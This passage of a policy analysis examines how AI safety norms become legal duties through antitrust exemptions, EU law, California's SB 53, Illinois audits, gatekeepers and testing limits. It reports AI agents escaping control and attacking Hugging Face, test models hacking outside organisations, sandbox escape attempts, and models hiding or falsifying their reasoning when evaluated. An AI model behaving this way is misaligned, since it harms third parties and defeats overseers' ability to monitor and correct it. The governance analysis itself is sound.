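so a 5 per cent chance of paying $2 billion (invented figures) means that the expected penalty for defecting has to be $100 million higher. The real damages might be smaller than lawyers fear, because customers would struggle to prove what they lost when a model they had never seen came out late. But a company's lawyers have to give their advice before any court has settled the question.

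### European law

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and expressly includes limits on production and technical development. An agreement to pause training could limit both. Prohibited agreements are void, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

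Article 101 allows an exception if an agreement meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. A common test could plausibly meet all four, but a halt by every leading developer would have trouble meeting the last condition.

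In the EU, companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement complies with competition law. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its informal safe harbour for standards written by competitors covers only sustainability, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, but its letters don't bind courts. An American antitrust waiver would not protect companies in Europe.

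The EU's Court of Justice has been more willing than the US Supreme Court to consider public interests other than competition. In 2002 it upheld a Dutch ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the ban protected the proper practice of law. But in 2023 it said that this reasoning cannot justify an agreement whose object is to restrict competition, so a common test is again easier to defend than a pause.

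A cartel case from 2021 shows why regulators distrust technical cooperation. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had legitimately worked together on systems that clean diesel exhaust, but they also agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers could similarly agree not to exceed a common safety standard.

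### Amodei's request

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), arguing for a slowdown because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned AI agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

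Amodei proposed three steps: first, each developer would admit outside evaluators; second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress; and third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He wrote that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and needed government support. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that he suggested American antitrust waivers so that companies could set standards together. Constantin describes the request as narrow because governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them.

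Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but did not commit his company to anything. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. A company can take steps on its own without either, including admitting evaluators, but it would need one of them to agree to a shared speed limit, the part of Amodei's plan that depends most on competitors.

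### What the exemption bill covers

Congress was already considering an exemption when Amodei wrote. In June, Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, offered a House amendment on the subject. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a very similar amendment to the annual defence bill. Its text is in the Congressional Record of 13 July 2026.

The Senate amendment would protect two activities. Companies could share information or help each other in good faith to deal with serious AI security risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement and theft by hostile states. They could also exchange information and assistance to coordinate a delay or limit on training or release, but only after notifying the attorney general in writing of the risk and the scope of the restriction; they would not need approval.

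If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial" part of the exchange served another purpose. This would be hard for companies that also profit from a delay. Latta's version, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), requires notice to the FTC as well. It lets either agency seek a court order to stop companies that act in bad faith or in an unreasonably anticompetitive way. But it keeps the notices secret, so the public might never learn that a pause had begun.

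The wording protects companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, but it does not expressly protect the promise to delay. The sponsors probably meant to cover the promise too, since companies must describe the "proposed coordinated delay" in their notice. A plaintiff could still argue otherwise, so developers would want Congress to fix the wording before they relied on it.

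The exemption also does little to make a pause binding, though it would lower the legal risk of keeping to one. It contains no penalty for a company that defects, and it explicitly excludes boycotts from the protection for sharing threat information. It does not repeat this exclusion for coordinated delays, but it also does not clearly allow the other companies to punish a defector by refusing to deal with it.

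Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill on 23 July, which is listed with the Senate Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). The House version has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). The president of a technology trade association says the bill's safeguards prevent it from excusing anticompetitive conduct (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Experts were still debating in November whether developers needed one.

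### Guidance, enforcement or a law

Critics of the industry thought Amodei was asking for the wrong thing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race, and amount to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. A letter from ARI (2026), signed by consumer and AI safety groups, asked the Senate to have the government write binding standards.

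Karpf is right that a market leader gains if a slowdown preserves its lead, but the slowdown could still be necessary. Tougher FTC enforcement would not by itself coordinate a slowdown, because it mostly punishes companies for what they have already done, and each company would still worry that its rivals were moving faster.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevented agencies and courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. During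 the pandemic in 2020, the department answered some medical suppliers within about a week.

A letter like that would probably be enough for sharing information about threats or running common tests, but it would protect a joint pause much less because it does not bind the states or private plaintiffs. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. This year they opened a joint inquiry into new ones, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would apply the rule of reason to a pause, but a judge could still disagree.

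Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold, because companies that obey such a law are not conspiring. Amodei has also moved in this direction. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include mandatory testing and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Under such a law, developers would not need their competitors to agree.

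## How does law turn private AI norms into duties?

A legislature can require AI developers to follow safety rules that others wrote. In other fields, NIH made following the Asilomar recommendations a condition of its grants, and Congress put FINRA's rulebook under the SEC's supervision. For AI, lawmakers have held companies to their own published promises, given legal weight to standards drafted by outside experts, and required outside checks that private firms carry out. Courts have an older method, comparing a company's conduct with the customs of its industry.

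### California enforces a company's own rules

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that an ability is dangerous, how it protects model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. Many developers had already promised much of this in Seoul. The legislature acknowledged that major developers published frameworks voluntarily, but found that some reported too little to protect the public.

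The company decides what its framework promises. If it breaks the framework, misleads people about its compliance or fails to report a serious incident, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic backed the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes.

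A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue. In the earlier example, a month's lead is worth $500 million to a developer, so one fine would leave it $499 million ahead, even if the attorney general were certain to sue and win. A court might find several violations in one release, but it would need to find 500 to cancel the gain. If SB 53 deters anyone, it is probably because a proven breach would embarrass the company and help other people sue it.

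SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change.

That same month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, partly over whether the framework's wording was clear. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune (2026) that a breach would be especially embarrassing because the law requires companies only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

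Detecting a breach depends largely on luck. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents.

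SB 53's reporting duty also did not cover the year's most prominent incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts an incident only if it involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

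A year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, judged it mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. They call it a critical first step, but write that California still needs to find better ways to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and settle basic matters such as how detailed a framework must be. Because the law's fines are so small, gathering evidence is a fairer test of it than deterrence, though the Hugging Face attack suggests that it has so far fallen short on evidence as well.

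### Europe's standards and its code of practice

The European Union has let private bodies fill in the details of its product laws since the 1980s. The law states a broad requirement, for example that a toy must be safe. The European Commission then asks European standards bodies to write the technical rules, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal. The rules are then a *harmonised standard*. A company that follows one gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities treat its product as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't has to prove by its own methods that its product complies, so most companies follow it.

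The EU's AI Act uses this system for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2023 the Commission requested standards due by the end of April 2025, but the drafting committee missed the deadline. The work had begun before legislators agreed on the final Act, and hundreds of experts from many countries had to reach consensus. They also could not copy international standards, because those dealt mostly with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people.

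With the standards unfinished, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The standards' drafters had good reasons for being late, but the delay gave companies more than a year without the obligations. An industry that helps write the standards therefore has little reason to hurry if it dislikes the law.

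For general-purpose models, the EU used a quicker substitute, a code of practice. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that independent experts led the drafting, with nearly 1,000 participants. The code, finished in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Developers who follow it decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test their models against that limit, and report serious incidents.

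A developer can use the code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, but signing the code does not create the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The European Commission promises signatories that it will reduce their paperwork and focus enforcement on whether they keep to the code.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral were among the first 26 signatories of the European Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta refused to sign, complaining that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It must still meet the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act, whereas a developer that stays out of a purely private body such as SAFA has no such duties.

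The penalties became available on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that its AI Office can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, and restrict or recall the model. A recall would end the $500 million gain in the example. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which exceeds that gain, but the fine alone would deter the developer only if its chance of paying the full amount were above 83 per cent.

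The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should make breaches easier to detect. The Office's main weakness may be that it acts too slowly. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its powers if these fail, so a developer that wants only a month's lead could get it by prolonging the dialogue. Models on the market before August 2025 are also exempt from enforcement until August 2027.

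### Who will audit for Illinois?

Illinois copied much of California's SB 53 and added a yearly independent audit. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. California's law and a similar one in New York only require a company to describe how it uses outside assessors.

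The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits starting in 2028. The company must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, where it departed from the rules, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A company that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

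The annual audit could make breaches much easier to detect. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, and need not judge whether the framework is adequate. A company with an undemanding framework can pass, as a chemical firm with modest goals could under Responsible Care. The company may also redact trade secrets and security details from the copy that the state can request.

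John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained during the debate that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports. Legislators then added requirements for auditors. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

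That probably excludes Curran's neighbour, but no official has to approve an auditor in advance. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that there is no licence, register or disciplinary board for AI auditors. Accounting firms know how to audit but have little experience with frontier models, while evaluation groups have the opposite problem. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company and would gain if AI auditing became a profession, but they describe the gap accurately.

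They also suggest that the ban on financial interests would exclude evaluators with research ties to developers. The statute does not clearly exclude them. For instance, it does not specify whether METR's free use of Anthropic's models would count as a financial interest.

SAFA, the developers' own organisation, plans to set qualifications for auditors. Illinois requires audits to follow "best practices" without naming a body to define them, so SAFA could end up deciding who is fit to audit the developers. Under a California bill, SB 813, a state agency would instead designate private "independent verification organizations", according to the California State Assembly. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft that would license similar bodies.

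### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter. The captains of these two had only their own radio sets, which did not work. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and few other owners did.

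In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that a trade's common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A radio was cheap and could have saved the barges.

American courts generally treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. If a model helped someone cause an accident, the victims' lawyers could show that the developer had skipped a test that its main competitors ran. That could count against the developer even if it had never joined the Frontier Model Forum or signed anything, so negligence law can apply a private norm to outsiders. A developer that had run every customary test would have a better defence, but could still lose if the whole industry had neglected an affordable precaution.

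Negligence law is limited because a case normally begins after the harm, and the victims have to prove that the missing precaution would have prevented it. A company also cannot pay more than everything it owns, so potential damage beyond that amount does not increase the penalty it expects.

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission can act before anyone is hurt. It enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving its customers. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.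 The FTC has not announced charges against either company.

The first penalty for breaking a public safety promise may be small, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It typically obtains an order that forbids the conduct, and can seek large fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook, for example, accepted an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. This route can turn a promise into a costly duty, but Facebook's penalty came seven years after the order.

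California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. Forfeiting profits could deter more than a fixed fine, because the amount would grow with the gain from the breach.

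OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The objection to being singled out is a reasonable complaint about fairness. As a legal defence, it resembles the tug owner's, although Bonta's case does not rest on negligence.

### What Washington has added

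Federal measures so far are mostly voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models can hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer can decline without breaking any rule, and Tech Jacks Solutions' *Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing Voluntary Federal Access to Frontier AI Models* adds that the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or clearance.

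The law firm Skadden thinks the voluntary arrangement could become a basis for firmer oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to make it mandatory (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026).

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. They differ in how much they leave to developers:

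| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving embedded evaluators the government backing that METR lacks. It has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

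### Will companies promise less?

Once a promise can lead to a lawsuit, a careful lawyer will advise a company to write "we may consider a delay" instead of "we will stop". Deception law strengthens this incentive to be vague, because a company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of breaking a promise.

It is unclear whether this has happened yet. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all added their clauses about careless rivals before SB 53 existed. Anthropic's larger retreat came soon after the law took effect, but its stated reasons plausibly explain the retreat without the law. The incentive still exists, and California does little to counter it. As written, SB 53 seems to let a company weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the change up to four weeks later. Requiring notice before a weaker version takes effect would prevent this.

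Europe limits the problem differently, by not letting signatories rewrite the code. But this raises the objection that unelected drafters are making law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of Europe's AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Standards bodies also usually sell their standards, but in 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had to release four of them, mostly on toys, because harmonised standards form part of EU law.

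Few people understand the technology, so governments cannot easily avoid relying on the same experts AI companies hire. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Elected governments can still reserve final approval for themselves. The European Commission checks a harmonised standard before it gains legal effect, whereas SB 53 does not require anyone to approve a framework.

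Private experts are well placed to decide how to test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk of disaster a company may impose on everyone else. Under SB 53 and SB 315, the company sets that limit itself, and neither law lets an official order a lower one.

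## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI?

The earlier cases give these answers to the five questions in the first section:

| Rule | Who was covered | Who could detect a breach | What a breach cost | Who stayed outside | Did the dangerous work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines | Institutions with NIH grants | Local committees, colleagues, reporters | Grants | Private companies, military programmes | It continued, with precautions |
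| 2015 statement on edited embryos | Researchers who chose to follow it | Colleagues who heard of a plan | Disapproval | Anyone willing to work in secret | No |
| DNA screening consortium | Members, who make most synthetic genes | Almost nobody, once a member had joined | Expulsion at worst | Hundreds of smaller suppliers | Doubtful, as most members failed a disputed test |
| Filtering of forged packets | All networks, as advice | Volunteers | Almost nothing | At least a quarter of tested networks | No |
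| Web certificate rules | Every authority that browsers trust | Anyone who searched the public logs | The whole business | Authorities that only a national browser trusts | Mostly, though mistakes continue |
| Disclosure deadlines | Any vendor with a reported flaw | The finder | Publication of the flaw | Finders who sell flaws | Vendors patched most flaws in time |
| Responsible Care | Association members | Nobody, then auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, never used | Owners of about two-thirds of plants | Pollution fell, probably for other reasons |
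| INPO | Every commercial reactor operator | Visiting inspectors | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure by the NRC | Most reactor start-ups | Reactors became safer, partly for other reasons |
| FINRA | Nearly all brokerage firms | Examiners, market surveillance | Fines, bars, expulsion | Investment advisers, insurance agents | Partly, as many offenders found new jobs |

### Three leaders and their followers

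As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable publicly available models. Three companies can negotiate a rule far more easily than 700 DNA suppliers could. Loke thought the AI community as a whole might be too big to govern itself, but that self-governance was more likely to work among the few groups trying to build the most general systems.

The trouble is that open-weight models follow closely behind proprietary ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a proprietary model on public sale had first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that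 tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months early in the year.

The real gap may be wider, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

A lag of a few months matters a great deal because an ability does not become less dangerous when the leaders build more capable models. In June the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 over cybersecurity concerns. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which has about the same overall score as Fable 5. An overall score is a poor measure of hacking skill, so Ergo may be less dangerous. But a rule that only the leaders follow may only delay when everyone gets the ability.

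Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. The developer can delete the original or change the licence, but copies on other people's servers keep working. Browsers reject expired certificates, but no program does a similar check before a downloaded model runs. A model's size gives a little protection. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it needs 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, though anyone who can pay can rent a big enough server.

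Chinese developers have little reason to join an American consortium. President Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI in a July speech in Shanghai. Kahn says the speech tempered speculation that Beijing might restrict exports of its best models. Strict American rules could also send customers to Chinese developers. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company said it had used a Chinese model for its defence because the safeguards on American models hindered this work.

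OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned Washington about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models would benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. That is a good reason to distrust the details of their proposals, but the difficulty of recalling released weights is still a real problem.

### Who controls something developers need?

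Browser makers could discipline certificate authorities because they controlled a list. Five kinds of company control something that AI developers need or want:

| Gatekeeper | What it could withhold | What it can see | Financial tie to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | New chips | Orders, but not what the chips compute | Nvidia invests in developers, and Google makes both chips and models |
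| Cloud providers | Computing power | How much a customer uses, but rarely what its models do | Large shareholdings, rent, and income from reselling models |
| Insurers | Cover for accidents and lawsuits | What the applicant discloses | Premiums |
| Large buyers | Contracts | How a model behaves in their own work | Usually none |
| App stores | Access to phone users | The app, but not the model behind it | A share of some subscriptions |

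Cloud providers have the most power, since a developer can't train or run a model without computing power. A provider that set a safety condition by itself would also avoid much of the antitrust risk of a joint boycott. But it might reduce the value of its own investment. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and had committed up to $40 billion more. If a cut-off reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, Google would lose $13.5 billion on paper. Amazon also has a large stake, and in late 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia committed to invest $5 billion and $10 billion in Anthropic, respectively. Google also competes with Anthropic, so even a cut-off for good safety reasons could look like an attack on a rival.

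One supplier of computing power has announced a safety condition. In May 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX leased a data centre to Anthropic, and Musk wrote that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The formal press release did not include this condition, according to Fortune (2026). Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) presumes that Musk, who also runs a competing developer, would himself decide what counts as harm. The condition may add little, because the lease runs for only 180 days, after which it can be ended with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Unlike the rules for certificates, the condition has no definition of a breach, no published evidence and no second gatekeeper to check the first one's judgement.

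Chip makers can refuse new orders but can't take back chips they have sold, so a developer that already has enough chips could finish a training run before the refusal affected it.

Insurers would probably have less influence over frontier AI developers than in the nuclear industry, where the insurer could see INPO's grades. American law does not require frontier developers to insure against harm caused by their models. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June, and a company that size can pay ordinary claims itself, while no insurer could cover a true catastrophe. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, does insure AI agents that meet its standard, but this mostly affects businesses that use or sell agents and puts less pressure on the laboratories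 that train the underlying models.

Large buyers have enforced safety rules before. Loke reports that big drug companies pressed DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. Banks and hospitals, most of which own no part of the AI developers, could demand similar tests of AI models. But buyers can also punish developers for caution, and the most conspicuous buyer, the Defense Department, has so far done so. Early in 2026, after Anthropic refused on safety grounds to loosen its limits on military use, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

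App stores matter least. Google's store requires apps that generate content to let users report offensive results, but this rule covers the app, not the underlying model. If Apple and Google removed a developer's app, the developer's business customers would still reach the model through their own software, and its staff could keep using stronger models never offered in any store.

### Models that never leave the company

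Anyone can search the public logs for a certificate that should not exist, but there is no such log for models that a company trains and uses only on its own systems.

Unreleased models matter more than they used to. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or perhaps impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it.

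Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But there is also public evidence. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In August, Anthropic's risk report described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to sell (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Hassabis's pre-release tests would never apply to a model like this because it would not be released.

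A company can also fail to notice what its own models have done. Anthropic announced on 30 July that models it was testing had hacked three outside organisations earlier in the year, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this had gone undetected. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, days after OpenAI had disclosed its own attack. Britain's AI Security Institute then documented 19 unsanctioned actions in cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. By late September, Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Many were failed attempts or came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had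 caused no known harm.

So outsiders can find breaches if they have access, and some of the checks would be simple, although verifying that a model itself is safe is much harder. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers in a survey whether they log all internal use of their frontier models and keep the records for at least 30 days. An evaluator could verify that in an afternoon, just as an NIH reviewer could verify that a laboratory had the right airlock.

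### Why safety tests settle less than protocol checks

Every browser that reads a certificate's dates gets the same answer, but an AI model's test result depends on how the tester words the request, which tools the model has, which safeguards are on and how many times the tester tries.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch. If each of Anthropic's three cases counts as one run out of 141,000, the rate is about one in 47,000. A test of 1,000 runs would then miss the behaviour 98 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 141,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once, and a popular model handles far more requests than that every day.

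Test design can also change the rate enormously. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a secure test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, about 700 times the rate above. But that test used tasks the model could not solve without escaping, and the two figures come from different models and measure different things. A regulator could not learn from either figure how often a model would misbehave at a bank. If SAFA set a limit of 1 per cent, a developer could pass or fail depending on who wrote the tasks.

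Nguyen and colleagues add that models soon reach the top of a benchmark's scale, so it can no longer distinguish between them, and that published results often omit their uncertainty. They want any new standards body to state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. This advice is honest, but following it would weaken enforcement, because a developer with $500 million at stake will cite the disclaimer against the body.

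A model may also behave well because it can detect that it is being tested. Developers have partly relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid this reasoning or gave a false account of it. If they are right, a good result could mean that a model is safe or that it is good at passing the test, and repeating the test would not show which.

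### Would one accident hurt every developer?

The law requires American nuclear operators to help pay for each other's accidents, and the public tends to fear all reactors after one fails. AI developers have no shared insurance pool, so their common interest in safety depends on how governments, customers and investors react to an accident at one of them.

The incidents of 2026 affected the whole industry in some ways. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its own records. A source told Axios that the attack had started a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about safety (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Company leaders called for a slowdown and more regulation.

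In other ways the companies still behaved as rivals. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). About two weeks later, as both companies prepared to go public, OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic, meanwhile, released versions of its models that addressed customers' complaints about cost and needless refusals. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but an AI developer can win a cautious competitor's customers within days, while a nuclear operator gains almost nothing when a distant reactor closes.

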